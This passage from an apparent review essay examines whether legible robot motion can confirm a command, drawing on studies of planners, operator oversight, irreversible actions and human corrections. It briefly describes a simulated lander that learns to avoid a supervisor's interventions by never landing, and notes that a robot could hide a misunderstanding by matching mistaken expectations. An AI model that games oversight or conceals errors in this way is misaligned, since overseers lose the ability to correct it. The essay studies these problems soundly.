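When an object completely hides the robot along part of its path, changing that part can't affect what the observer infers. The planner therefore sends the robot straight through the hidden area and exaggerates its motion only where the observer can see it. In one test, the hidden area had a small window, and the planner steered the dot representing the robot past it. People inferred the goal better than when the planner ignored the obstruction (94 usable responses, p = .010).

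A planner of this kind needs the observer's location. That is a reasonable requirement at a shared table, but the vehicle's operator might be watching from across a field or through the vehicle's own camera. *Legibot* (2024), a planner for service robots, also accounts for the person's field of view. It excludes any part of the path outside that field of view from the legibility score, and adds a penalty that encourages the robot to stay in view.

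In a hallway, it may also be more useful for a robot to reveal which side it will pass on than where it is going, since the passing side is mainly what someone who meets it needs to know. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares robots that make their goal legible with robots that make their passing side legible. Its hypothesis is that people will read the passing side faster and more accurately.

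### Formulas that disagree with people

Scoring a path with a formula is much easier than showing it to people, so it matters how well the formulas predict what people infer. The best evidence on this is Wallkotter and colleagues' comparison of ten formulas. They recruited 640 people to watch a real robot arm make one of eight movements, stopped at four stages, and another 102 to watch two movements of a simulated arm from one of three angles.

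In the first set, the correlation between a formula's scores and people's success in guessing the goal was typically around 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the movements identically. One formula did much better, but only because it uses people's guesses as an input, so it takes as much work as asking people directly. Several formulas ranked the movements backwards because they penalise long paths. A video that shows more of a movement makes the goal easier to guess, but it also shows a longer path.

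Dragan and Srinivasa's formula did about as well as most of the others in the first set, but in the second it favoured a straight movement that people found less legible. That result depends on a single pair of movements, and none of the formulas was tuned to the scenes. Still, a correlation of 0.5 means a new planner can score better than an old one on a formula without being any clearer to people watching.

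### Learned observer models

If the formulas are unreliable, a robot could learn from people directly. One earlier system, by Busch and others, adjusted a robot's movements according to how well observers guessed its goal. But a robot that learns movements this way usually has to learn again when the scene changes.

*SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) proposes learning only the observer model and leaving the rest of the planner unchanged. Its neural network takes a position and a possible goal, and estimates how strongly passing through that position suggests that goal. Adding up the estimates along a path gives a score for each goal, and the system converts these scores into probabilities. Because the network considers one goal at a time, it can handle scenes with more or fewer goals than those in its training data.

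The network learned from 100,000 simulated arm movements in 250 scenes. It reproduced four existing formulas with an accuracy of roughly 90% or more, including in scenes with new numbers of goals. But the labels came from the formulas rather than people, so the experiment shows that the network can learn this type of observer model, including any mistakes the model makes.

Wallkötter and colleagues chose these labels partly to find out how much human data they would need. The network needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy. If each one required 80 viewers, about the number who watched each movement in their study of the real arm, people would have to make 800,000 judgements. The researchers hope to reduce that number by choosing the examples more carefully.

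### Diffusion models with adjustable legibility

More recent planners use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a path by removing a little noise at a time. The training examples determine the kind of paths the model generates. *Legibility Diffuser* (Bronars, Cheng and Xu, 2024) trained a diffusion model on human demonstrations and steered it away from the wrong goal while it generated a path.

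Shi and colleagues' system produces paths at a requested level of legibility, using one diffusion model to draw the path and another to turn it into robot actions. For training, they generated a wide variety of curves and ranked them by a formula that considers only how close each point is to the competing goals. They labelled the curves from −1 for the lowest-ranked to 1 for the highest. A setting of 0 therefore marks the middle of the ranking, whatever that path looks like, although they describe it as the most predictable. In simulation, the system's most legible setting roughly matched Legibility Diffuser on a formula score for distance from the wrong goal. For one target in a flat scene, it scored 1.96 against Legibility Diffuser's 1.97, while an ordinary diffusion planner scored 1.54.

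A robot does not need to exaggerate its motion when its goal is already obvious. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for this, in which the software draws an ellipse covering the area between the robot and its goal. If another goal falls inside the ellipse, the planner switches to its legible style. Otherwise, it takes an efficient path.

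The comparison was in simulation, with efficiency scaled so that 0 and 1 roughly match the worst and best training examples. When a wheeled robot chose between easily confused goals, an ordinary diffusion planner scored 0.77 for efficiency, the new method 0.47 and Legibility Diffuser 0.02. But Legibility Diffuser kept furthest from the wrong goal, with 0.85 against 0.64 for the new method. When the goals were easy to tell apart, the new method was the most efficient, at 0.85.

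Distance from the wrong goal has the same weakness as the original legibility score, since a robot can always increase it by moving further away. The new method's training data limits this, because the method is unlikely to produce a more exaggerated path than it has seen. This limit works a little like a trust region, but the researchers generated the training curves by computer and did not set the limit by asking people when a path starts to look strange.

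Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran their method on a real arm, which shows that the planned paths are practical, but they leave tests with observers to future work. The method took an average of five seconds to compute a movement, about the same as the diffusion planner it builds on. That is a long pause for a robot that is supposed to save time by starting at once, and an operator might be able to check a route on a map in that time.

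Some evidence from human participants supports a method with adjustable legibility. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person steer it, with a weight that sets how much the robot exaggerates its motion. The paper reports that legible motion reduced participants' physical effort by 27%.

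## What early movement can and cannot reveal

The planners described so far are designed to show where a robot is going, but a command usually specifies more than a destination. Suppose that at noon on a December day the operator tells the vehicle, "Inspect the building by the bridge and the two sheds beyond it, then go to the depot. Don't cross the river after dark, and stop if you see smoke." The vehicle's software must choose a destination, a route, an order for the inspections, and a way of passing anyone the vehicle meets. It must also identify what the operator has forbidden and what should make the vehicle stop. How soon the vehicle's movements could reveal a mistake depends on which of these the software got wrong.

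### The order of tasks

An operator who knows everything the vehicle has to do may still not know what it will do next. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) defines the t-predictability of a plan as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions correctly infers all the remaining actions. When t is zero, this is ordinary predictability.

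In one example, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts at target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of 1, 2 and 3 unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, people can easily guess that it will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5. A planner for legible motion communicates a fixed goal, whereas this planner can also change the end of the plan, so it looks for an ending that people can predict from the beginning.

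The observer model is the familiar one, in which a plan's probability falls exponentially with its cost. Once the observer has seen the first t actions, only the cost of the remaining ones counts:

P(rest | goal, first t actions) = exp(−β × cost of the rest) ÷ sum of exp(−β × cost) over every way to finish

Suppose the vehicle is 4.5 units from the warehouse and 8.5 from each shed. The sheds are 5 units from the warehouse and 8 from each other, β is 1, and the depot can be ignored. The two shortest routes go to the warehouse first and are 17.5 units long. From there the vehicle could go to either shed, so the operator has an even chance of guessing the rest. If the vehicle goes to a shed first and then the warehouse, the route is 18.5 units long, about 6% more. Once the vehicle has reached that first shed, the operator's probability of guessing the rest correctly is 0.95, because leaving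 the warehouse until last would add 3 units. Before the vehicle moved, though, the operator would have given this route a probability of only 0.13, against 0.36 for each of the two shortest routes.

The formula does not penalize inefficiency in the first t actions, so a planner that follows it will produce a wasteful start if the rest becomes clear. Similarly, maximizing the legibility score without a trust region allows endless detours. Here the waste is limited because the robot can only reorder its stops, but people still noticed it.

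In an online experiment, Fisac and colleagues showed 200 participants layouts of five or six targets in which a robot had visited zero, one or two, then asked them to click on the remaining targets in the order they expected. Each of three planners was designed for a different number of observed visits (zero, one or two). People generally predicted best when they saw the number of visits the planner was designed for, although after two visits, the planner designed for two was not significantly better than the one designed for one. The researchers had picked layouts where the planners gave different plans and the expected gain was large, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary layout.

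The model's probabilities correlated with people's actual success at 0.87, compared with a typical value of about 0.5 in Wallkotter and colleagues' comparison of motion formulas. Some of this agreement probably arises because both the model and people have fewer targets left to guess as they see more of them. But it may also be easier to model how people guess the order of a few stops than how they interpret a curved motion through the air.

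Some participants found the planner that assumed two targets misleading or remarked on its "weird starting points". One person who had seen fewer than two targets wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." The researchers suggest that a planner should balance several values of t, since an operator may look up at any moment.

Fourteen people then tested the planner that assumed one target, each steering a toy robot by smartphone alongside an autonomous one. The autonomous robot visited five points on the floor, and the person had to reach the third, fourth and fifth before it did. People succeeded more often with this planner than with the shortest-route planner (p < .001), and 12 of the 14 preferred it.

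The same idea applies to choosing a route. Fisac and colleagues calculate that a robot that can go through either of two openings should take the narrower one, because it leaves fewer reasonable ways to continue.

All of this assumes that the observer has the right goal in mind. An operator who thinks the vehicle is going to the warehouse and the sheds will predict the rest of its route from that belief, even if its list contains the pump house.

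### Plans made of named actions

Many robots plan in named actions, such as "load the crate" or "open the door", before they plan any motion. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and changes it causes. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, by Persiani and Hellström, gives a method for making such plans legible with existing software. The method works for any problem written in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems.

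Their program first asks an ordinary planner for up to 200 different plans that reach the robot's goal. It then steps through each plan and checks how well the actions so far fit each candidate goal:

fit = cost of the cheapest plan for that goal ÷ cost of the cheapest plan for that goal that includes the actions seen so far

A fit of 1 means that the robot has wasted nothing so far if this is its goal. The program turns the fits into probabilities and scores the plan by how close they are to certainty about the true goal, averaged over all the steps. It then subtracts a penalty for the plan's length and picks the plan with the highest score.

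Because the fit is a ratio, it stays the same if every cost doubles, whereas the cost difference that Dragan and Srinivasa use would double too. But the same detour lowers the fit less in a longer plan. Two wasted steps lower it to 0.67 when the lowest-cost plan has four steps, but only to 0.95 when it has 40. Persiani and Hellström also gave every step equal weight in their tests, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's score gives more weight to clarity early in the motion.

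Tests of the method covered nine standard sets of planning problems, with four candidate goals in each problem. With no penalty for length, the most legible plans for delivering packages scored about three times as high as the shortest plans but were also about three times as long. For stacking blocks, the most legible plans scored 2.4 times as high and were six times as long, because they contained loops of actions that kept pointing to the goal. With a small penalty, the delivery plans were 17% longer than the shortest ones and scored 43% higher. With no penalty, plans for moving around a grid were 35% longer and scored 3% higher, and plans in a set of problems about network intrusions showed no gain in score.

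The gain also depended on how much the observer could see. When a simulated observer missed 80% of the details, the improvement shrank from threefold to 15% for package delivery but rose from nothing to 16% for intrusions. Persiani and Hellström conclude that it is hard to predict how much a given kind of task will benefit. No people took part, so it is also unknown whether anyone would find these plans clearer.

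One example of the method is a scout robot that searches a building for people while a commander follows its position on a map. The scout announces its goal at the start, then moves legibly so that the commander can keep track of it. The scout has detected obstacles that are missing from the commander's map, so it plans a route that will look distinctive on that map, even though the route crosses some of the obstacles. The commander can infer the destination but may wonder why the robot is so slow.

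### Which side to pass on

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* reports two studies of people meeting a robot in a hallway. In the first, 45 people walked up and down a hallway two metres wide, putting stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot came the other way at 0.33 metres per second. Each person met the robot under five control methods. One made the robot's destination legible, three made the side it would pass on legible, and one added no signal.

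| What the robot signalled | Seconds before closest approach when a safe gap was assured | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side already emerging | 1.63 | 0.23 | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adapted to the person's path | 1.16 | 0.19 | 5.66 |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 1.22 | 0.18 | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.14 | 5.05 |
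| Destination | 0.08 | 0.09 | 4.62 |

The second column shows how early the person and the robot settled on courses that would take them past each other at least 0.8 metres apart. This happened about a second earlier with all three passing-side methods than with the other two. People also walked more smoothly with the passing-side methods than with the robot that signalled its destination. One participant described that robot as taking "the same path I was moving".

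The robot always drove to the other end of the hallway, so its destination was never in doubt. Since the two ends lay in opposite directions, the most legible path was the straight one, which put the robot in the person's way. The study is therefore good evidence that a robot gains little by signalling what people already know, but weak evidence against showing destinations in general.

It is less clear whether people read the robot's intentions any better. Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was heading did not differ significantly between the methods, and the researchers added the timing measure after seeing this. A robot that moves aside early widens the gap even if the person has inferred nothing, and the robots that signalled a side did more of the avoiding. The benefit did not come only from following local custom, though, since the robot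 with a randomly fixed side passed on the customary side about half the time.

In the second study, another 45 people did the same job while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot either used one of the two adaptive passing-side methods or gave no signal, and the undistracted comparison came from the first study. The distracted people walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11. A safe gap was assured 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach with the two signalling methods, and 0.81 seconds before it with no signal. People walked significantly more smoothly when the robot reinforced the emerging side than when it gave no signal.

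Yet their ratings of the three robots did not differ significantly. The researchers had expected signalling to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence that it did. The distraction may have been fairly mild, since 91% of the participants answered every question correctly.

A pedestrian benefits from smoother walking even if they never notice what caused it, but an operator has to notice what the robot's movement implies before they can object to it.

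### What the first turn leaves open

If the vehicle leaves the road to the right, the operator can see that it is heading for the warehouse. Suppose its software also has the wrong hour for the instruction "don't cross the river after dark". "Dark" is set to start at 9 p.m., a setting left over from summer, although the December sun sets before five. The warehouse and the sheds are on the near side of the river, and the depot is on the far side. At noon, the vehicle would drive exactly the same way whether the setting was right or wrong.

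By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two interpretations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. When both lead to the same path, an operator who was 90% sure that the vehicle had understood the rule should still be 90% sure after watching it turn. A correct turn might slightly raise confidence in the software overall, but choosing the right building is very weak evidence that the vehicle knows when it gets dark. If the vehicle has misread the rule, the operator will find out at six in the evening, when it breaks the rule by driving onto the bridge.

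A robot's movement can fail to reveal a constraint it follows, even when legibility is defined broadly. Sreedharan and colleagues define legibility as reducing the observer's uncertainty about the model a robot is using, which includes its starting situation, its goal, and its possible actions and their costs. A constraint can be part of such a model. But while every successful trip ends at the robot's goal, a constraint affects the path only if the robot would otherwise have broken it.

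*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) analyzes how much a robot can learn about forbidden areas by watching someone avoid them. The same reasoning applies when a person watches a robot. If the demonstrator always takes the best permitted path by some measure, such as distance, any better path must break a rule. When the measure is distance, a straight path reveals nothing, because no shorter one exists. The paper also proves that an observer can be certain only about the outer edge of a forbidden area, to a depth of one step of movement. The interior stays uncertain because a shortcut through it would also have to cross the edge.

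In the smallest example, any of the 25 squares in a grid might be forbidden, which gives about 33.5 million possibilities. Four demonstrations rule out all but three if the observer considers the shorter paths not taken, and all but 256 if the observer looks only at the squares visited. No further demonstration could separate the last three. That is a lot to learn from four demonstrations, but the program had an exact definition of what the demonstrator was minimising and could list every shorter path. An operator watching one vehicle on real ground has no such definition and cannot list those paths.

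Even a visible detour can be hard to interpret. If the vehicle reaches the bridge at dusk and turns away, the operator learns that something is stopping it from crossing, but the cause could be the rule about darkness, a flood warning or a low battery. Conditions for stopping are even harder to check because, until there is smoke, a vehicle that will stop for it drives just like one that won't.

### Making a constraint visible

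A robot could choose a route on which its constraints do make a difference. People do something like this when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), 58 people moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some simply did the task, while others knew that another person would watch their moves to work out which colours were safe on a different grid.

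People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it wandered across all the safe colours and looped back and forth where two of them met. On average, they revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard learning program also inferred the values of the colours more accurately from the routes of people showing the task than from those of people only doing it.

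These loops didn't lower participants' scores, because steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, and both groups won about the same number of points. A vehicle, however, uses time and battery power on every loop. It is also easier to show that something is allowed than that it is forbidden. A person can show that orange tiles are safe by walking on one, but can show that they carry a penalty only by avoiding them where crossing would clearly have been shorter. To show that it won't cross the river after dark, the vehicle would have to drive up to it then, with a reason to cross, and turn round. It can't do this at noon, and if it did it at night only to make a point, the operator might well think it had broken down.

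*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposes showing people examples of the robot's behaviour in a training phase instead. A self-driving car on an empty motorway drives the same way whether it is cautious or aggressive, but when it has to merge near another car, it either cuts in ahead or brakes and merges behind it. A program picks the most informative situations for a passenger to see. People learned best when the examples covered every strategy the car might use, including both ways of merging.

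Training of this kind suits lasting traits, such as how much space a vehicle leaves around people. It is less useful for a rule the operator made up that morning, and a command with four such rules might need four demonstrations. The vehicle's software could simulate an evening at the bridge and show the operator the result, but that would be an explicit preview, and a sentence such as "No crossing after 9 p.m." would be quicker and would expose the mistake before the vehicle moved.

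## The argument that motion can confirm a command

A wrong hour for nightfall can stay hidden until evening, but a vehicle heading for the wrong building may give itself away within seconds. The case for letting motion replace a question is therefore strongest for goals. The robot acts on its interpretation without asking, and if it has misunderstood, the operator sees this and stops it. For that to work, six things have to be true:

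1. The robot's interpretation is among the operator's candidate goals.
2. The robot's early motion separates that interpretation from the others.
3. The operator is watching.
4. The operator notices the mismatch and objects.
5. Enough time remains to stop the robot.
6. The robot or the operator can undo whatever the robot did before it stopped.

Each of these is plausible, but the argument depends on all of them. If each holds nine times in ten when the ones above it hold, the operator catches and reverses only about 53% of misunderstandings. For the operator to catch and reverse 90%, each would have to hold about 98% of the time.

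### Whether the motion gives the mistake away

The opening example fails at the first item on the list because the operator has forgotten the pump house. Many ambiguous commands will fail there for the same reason. Sreedharan and colleagues allow for this in their definition of legibility and note that a high score may then be impossible to achieve.

The operator can object without knowing where the robot is going. The argument therefore requires only that the robot's motion be a visibly poor way to reach the goal the operator meant.

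But a legibility planner can only steer away from goals on the robot's list. If the warehouse is missing from the vehicle's map, the planner won't exaggerate the vehicle's path to rule it out, and most of the efficient route to the pump house may also be a sensible route to the warehouse. If both buildings are on the list, the software already has the information it needs to ask the operator which one they meant.

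A planner that tries to match the operator's expectations could make matters worse. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot can look explicable by behaving as an observer with a mistaken understanding of it would expect, which they compare to a white lie. A vehicle built to avoid surprising its operator could therefore hide a misunderstanding until it was nearly at the wrong door.

Even when the operator has both goals in mind, the robot's early motion has to overcome the operator's expectation that it understood the command. In the earlier example with goals at (3,4) and (−3,4), the operator meant the left goal and gave the right one a probability of 0.10. If the robot drives straight towards the right goal, that probability passes one half after about 2.3 units of the 5-unit trip. If it moves sideways instead, the probability passes one half after about 1.9 units, but the trip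 becomes about 21% longer. Exaggeration reveals the mistake somewhat sooner, but an operator who trusts the robot still needs to see a good part of the trip.

### Whether the operator objects

People give goal-level commands so they can attend to something else. An operator who has to watch the vehicle for its first half-minute loses some of that benefit, and one who looks away at the wrong moment misses the turn that reveals its goal. A route drawn on a screen, by contrast, stays there until someone reads it. A glance at the vehicle could be enough, however, if it signals before making a revealing move.

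People who use software agents seem to keep watching after they stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software. Newer users let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic reasonably interprets this as active monitoring, although experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The figures don't measure how many mistakes passed without an interruption.

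People watching a robot may also fail to notice its mistakes. The eight people who supervised simulated robots in *Q-OIL* (2026) tended to step in when progress stalled, and novices in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) waited for clear signs such as the robot stopping. Supervisors who rely on such signs could miss the error when a vehicle drives briskly to the wrong building.

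Some people who notice will still say nothing. The speech-software company Nuance warns designers in *Requesting confirmation* that callers may feel reluctant to correct an implicit check, or unsure how to. Legible motion adds another reason to hesitate. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that people who know a robot is trying to be legible may tolerate inefficient behaviour because they take it for communication. An operator who has learned that the vehicle swings wide on purpose might excuse a turn that is wrong.

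The best remedy is probably to let the operator object without disrupting the mission much. If the only control is an emergency stop that cancels the mission, the operator will want to be sure before pressing it. The operator can press a pause button while still unsure, because a mistake delays the vehicle by only a few seconds.

### Two roads

For an objection to come in time, the following has to hold:

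time when the motion becomes clear + time to notice and object + signal delay + time to stop < time of no return

Suppose the vehicle reaches a junction where the left road leads to the pump house and the right road to the warehouse. It turns left at 3 metres per second. The operator takes four seconds to notice and press the button, the radio link adds half a second, and the vehicle takes one more second to brake. It stops 15 metres down the wrong road and needs five seconds to back up at the same speed, so the misunderstanding wastes about ten seconds. The argument works well here because the operator is attentive and the vehicle has room to reverse.

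If the routes to the buildings split ten minutes from the start, the vehicle drives the same way for those ten minutes whichever building it has chosen. Exaggerating its motion does not help, because there is only one road to follow. An operator who watched it set off has to watch again when it turns to see which building it chose. The vehicle could, however, send the operator its plan while it drives the shared stretch.

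Suppose instead that the left road drops down a bank too steep for the vehicle to climb back up. The turn is just as easy to see, but a few seconds after it the vehicle can no longer return. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robots that can get permanently stuck, safety models detected danger accurately from camera images, but intervening worked only when the robot could still avoid the trap. Otherwise, the warning was useful only for calling a person to help.

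Judging whether an action can be undone should also take into account the cost of undoing it. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) examines whether a robot or software agent can reverse an action within a set budget, even in the worst case. If it can't, the agent can consult a person before acting. In the paper's example, a shopping program may put an item in a basket without approval, but may need approval to place an order if returning the goods would be expensive. By this test, the vehicle could take the flat road without asking but should ask before going down the bank.

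### When the first step is irreversible

A farm robot stands between two rows of seedlings with a spray nozzle on each side. The operator tells it to "spray the weedy row", but both rows have weeds. The robot starts by opening a valve. The operator first sees which row it chose when herbicide lands on the plants, which is also the time of no return, so even a perfectly attentive operator can't object in time.

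A designer can often put a reversible movement before the irreversible one. The robot could swing a spray arm over the row it has chosen and hold it there for three seconds before opening the valve. This restores the operator's chance to object, but the robot has to wait for the operator, as it would with a preview. If it sprays when the three seconds are up, it also treats silence as permission for an irreversible action.

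*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for a repair robot on the Moon. The robot may take a reversible step unless a precondition is known to be false, but it may take an irreversible step only after verifying every precondition. It can reach for a spare part in the slot listed in the records, since finding the slot empty would waste only seconds. Removing a module from a unit that is still powered would cause permanent damage, so the robot must verify the physical conditions and have permission from the ground before it removes one.

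The same rule would suit the sprayer if its designers treated "the operator meant this row" as a precondition. The robot could then move to the row it assumed the operator meant, but would need a definite yes before spraying. Nuance similarly advises that telephone systems confirm explicitly before taking an action they cannot undo.

How much time this would take depends on how often irreversible steps occur. In its study of software agents, Anthropic classified about 0.8% of nearly a million actions as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, asking every time would hardly slow anyone down. Robots that spray, cut or drill would presumably have to ask much more often.

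### What an operator's silence means

If a subordinate has reported an intention and will act unless refused, the commander's silence is some evidence of approval. When a robot signals its intention through motion, it may have no way to tell whether anyone noticed and understood the signal.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses a simple mathematical model to describe when letting a robot proceed would amount to approval. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. The human knows how good or bad the action would be, so a rational human will stop a harmful action and allow a useful one. Permission is therefore good evidence that the action is useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) examines what happens when the robot can't always trust the human to be rational.

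Even a perfectly rational operator of a moving vehicle is in a weaker position than the human in the game, who knows what the robot proposes to do and makes a choice about it. The operator has to work out the proposal from a few metres of driving, and may never have made a choice at all. *The Off-Switch Game* mentions uncertainty about the robot's plans as one of the complications its simple model leaves out.

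A related problem arises when robots learn from being stopped. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lander with a supervisor who stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. When the lander learned only to avoid being stopped, it did so by never landing. Avoiding stops ensures the right behaviour only if the supervisor stops every departure from the right action, because stopping just one kind of mistake still allows many other bad behaviours.

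*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) makes the opposing case that the moments when a person does not intervene also carry information about whether the robot is acting well. Its method models how a person decides to intervene, and it can learn from a handful of interventions. The two papers are compatible. The absence of an intervention is informative to the extent that the person would have intervened if the robot had made a mistake, so its value depends on a good estimate of how likely that was.

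Suppose the vehicle misinterprets one command in ten and the operator never stops it by mistake. If the first four conditions in the list each hold nine times in ten, as before, the operator objects to about 66% of misunderstandings. Silence then raises the probability that the vehicle understood the command from 0.90 to 0.96. If the operator has gone to answer the telephone, the probability stays at 0.90, but the vehicle cannot tell this silence from that of an operator who is watching.

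An operator's silence should therefore count only as a sign that they noticed no error. It comes closer to approval if separate evidence shows that they were watching and could tell a correct motion from a wrong one, and even then it applies only to what the motion revealed.

### The test in *Legible Shared Autonomy*

The closest direct test of the argument is *Legible Shared Autonomy*, by Jinwei Liu and colleagues. In shared autonomy, a robot combines a person's input with its own assistance towards the goal it infers, for example when someone with a motor impairment steers a robot arm. The person can't see which goal the robot has inferred. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, efficient help towards one looks like help towards the other, so the person keeps steering even when the robot has inferred the right goal.

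The robot infers the goal from the person's steering, using a model in which people prefer moves that bring them closer to their goal with little effort. It then applies the same model to its own possible moves:

legibility of a move = log P(move | inferred goal) − log P(move | most easily confused other goal)

A positive score means that the move looks more like steering towards the inferred goal than towards any other. A score near zero is ambiguous, and a negative one points to the wrong goal. The robot chooses the move with the highest value of:

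λ × legibility − distance left to the inferred goal after the move

The weight λ sets how much legibility matters, and when it is zero the robot gives ordinary, efficient help. Because the formula scores one move at a time instead of a whole path, the robot can respond immediately as the person steers. The system ran 30 times a second.

Suppose the robot is at (0,0), the inferred goal is at (3,4), the other goal is at (−3,4), and the model's sensitivity to progress is 1. A unit move straight toward the inferred goal has a legibility of 0.82 and leaves 4 units to go. A unit move sideways has a legibility of 1.18 and leaves 4.47 units. Of these two, the robot picks the sideways move once λ is above about 1.3. The distance term limits exaggeration, and the software also limits it by considering only moves within a cone around the direct one.

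The system also adjusts the person's share of control, which starts at 0.6 and falls toward a minimum of 0.2 as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the inferred goal. If the person lets go of the stick, the robot takes over completely, so a lack of input in effect counts as approval.

In the first study, 20 people used a game controller to steer a dot across a screen towards one of two goals that were very close together. Each completed 15 trials, five at each of three values of λ. Halfway through each trial, the system paused and the participants said whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred. They rated the robot's behaviour in separate trials.

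| Legibility weight (λ) | Said the robot understood | Named the inferred goal correctly | Intuitiveness (1 to 10) | Collaboration (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

People correctly named the robot's goal little more than half the time with standard help and almost always with legible help. The moderate setting produced most of this gain. Some participants found the highest setting too assertive, which may explain why it was more intuitive but no better to work with.

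These are large effects, but the participants knew which goal they wanted. Someone who feels that the robot has understood will naturally name their own goal as the one it inferred, and that answer will be correct whenever the robot has inferred the goal correctly. The matching percentages in the two legible conditions fit that explanation as well as they fit careful reading of the motion. Distinguishing the two explanations would require trials in which the robot had inferred the other goal.

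The second study used a real six-jointed arm and two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Fifteen people each completed ten trials, half with standard help and half with legible help. Legible help reduced their control effort, measured as the average strength of their steering input, by 27%. Their ratings rose from 5.08 to 8.25 for intuitiveness and from 5.28 to 8.17 for collaboration. The task took 12% longer with legible help (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91), and the test statistic implies that no participant was faster on average with the legible robot.

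Liu and colleagues did not pause the arm to ask which box it was heading for, because stopping it could have been unsafe and would have disrupted the task. They suggest that people used less effort because they recognised that the robot had understood and handed over control sooner. This explanation is likely, and handing over is the right response when the robot has understood. But if people also relaxed when the robot was wrong, the 27% reduction in effort would be a bad result.

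The design also automatically met several conditions that the argument depends on. There were only two goals, the participants knew both, and they were watching because they were steering. A person holding the stick can object by pushing it, whereas the vehicle's operator would have to stop other work and reach for a control.

Neither study evaluated confident wrong inferences, which confirmation is meant to catch. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that legible, high-authority help could make a wrong belief more salient and harder for the user to ignore. Suppose the robot has inferred the wrong box with full confidence and is close to it, and the person pushes the stick directly away at full speed. If the person has 0.2 of the control and the robot has 0.8, the arm initially keeps moving towards the wrong box at 60% of full speed. The push also counts as evidence against the robot's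 inference, so the person should regain control as the robot's confidence falls. An experimenter could make the robot infer the wrong box in some trials, then measure how many people push and how long they take to regain control.

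## Whether people correct a legible robot sooner

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, but their robot arm worked on its own instead of sharing control. They had the arm head for the wrong place in many trials and recorded when people stepped in.

To correct a vehicle, an operator has to recognise where it is going, judge that this is the wrong place, and act. Planners for legible motion are designed to speed up recognition. An operator who recognises the goal early can also judge it early, but may still wait before acting. Most of the experiments described so far measured only recognition, since the participants had nothing to correct.

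### Sixty people and an arm that made mistakes

Each of the 60 participants stood beside the arm while it picked up coloured shapes and placed them in holes of the same colour. They watched 64 placements and could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they liked. When they let go, the arm went to the nearest hole. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact the arm followed a script, and everyone received the full payment.

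Half the participants supervised a good robot, which was set to succeed in 75% of its trials, and half supervised a poor one, which was set to succeed in 25%. In half of the planned mistakes the arm aimed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it aimed for a spot close to the right hole. Each participant saw only one kind of motion: legible, predictable or illegible. In illegible motion, the arm started towards a hole that was not its target. This made six groups of ten.

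Wang and colleagues expected people to correct the legible robot earlier and to judge more accurately when it needed correcting, but they found no evidence of either.

| Robot | Motion | Average time of first correction | Share of the planned path still to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Legible | 13.6 seconds | 16% |
| Good | Predictable | 13.5 seconds | 14% |
| Poor | Legible | 14.8 seconds | 4% |
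| Poor | Predictable | 14.3 seconds | 5% |

People let the arm travel most of the way before they touched it, whichever type of motion it used. Even illegible motion did not significantly change how accurately they judged when to step in. If they had been acting on the arm's first movements, illegible motion should have caused many mistaken corrections.

The robot's competence did affect the timing. People corrected the good robot about a second earlier than the poor one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it more and wait longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected a lot of the good robot and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, but gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt. People who had to correct three placements in four may also have settled into a routine of guiding the shape in at the end. The difference is less certain than one would infer from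 its small p-values, because the analysis treated 1,950 corrections from only 60 people as independent.

### How many mistakes people missed

Wang and colleagues report that people missed about 11% of the necessary corrections with the poor robot and 3% with the good one. The 11% figure is inconsistent with the paper's other numbers. The poor robot planned 1,440 mistakes, and its supervisors made 1,411 corrections. If they missed 11% of the mistakes, they corrected about 1,278, and the other 133 corrections must have interrupted placements that would have succeeded. That would be 28% of the planned successes, but the reported figure is 2%.

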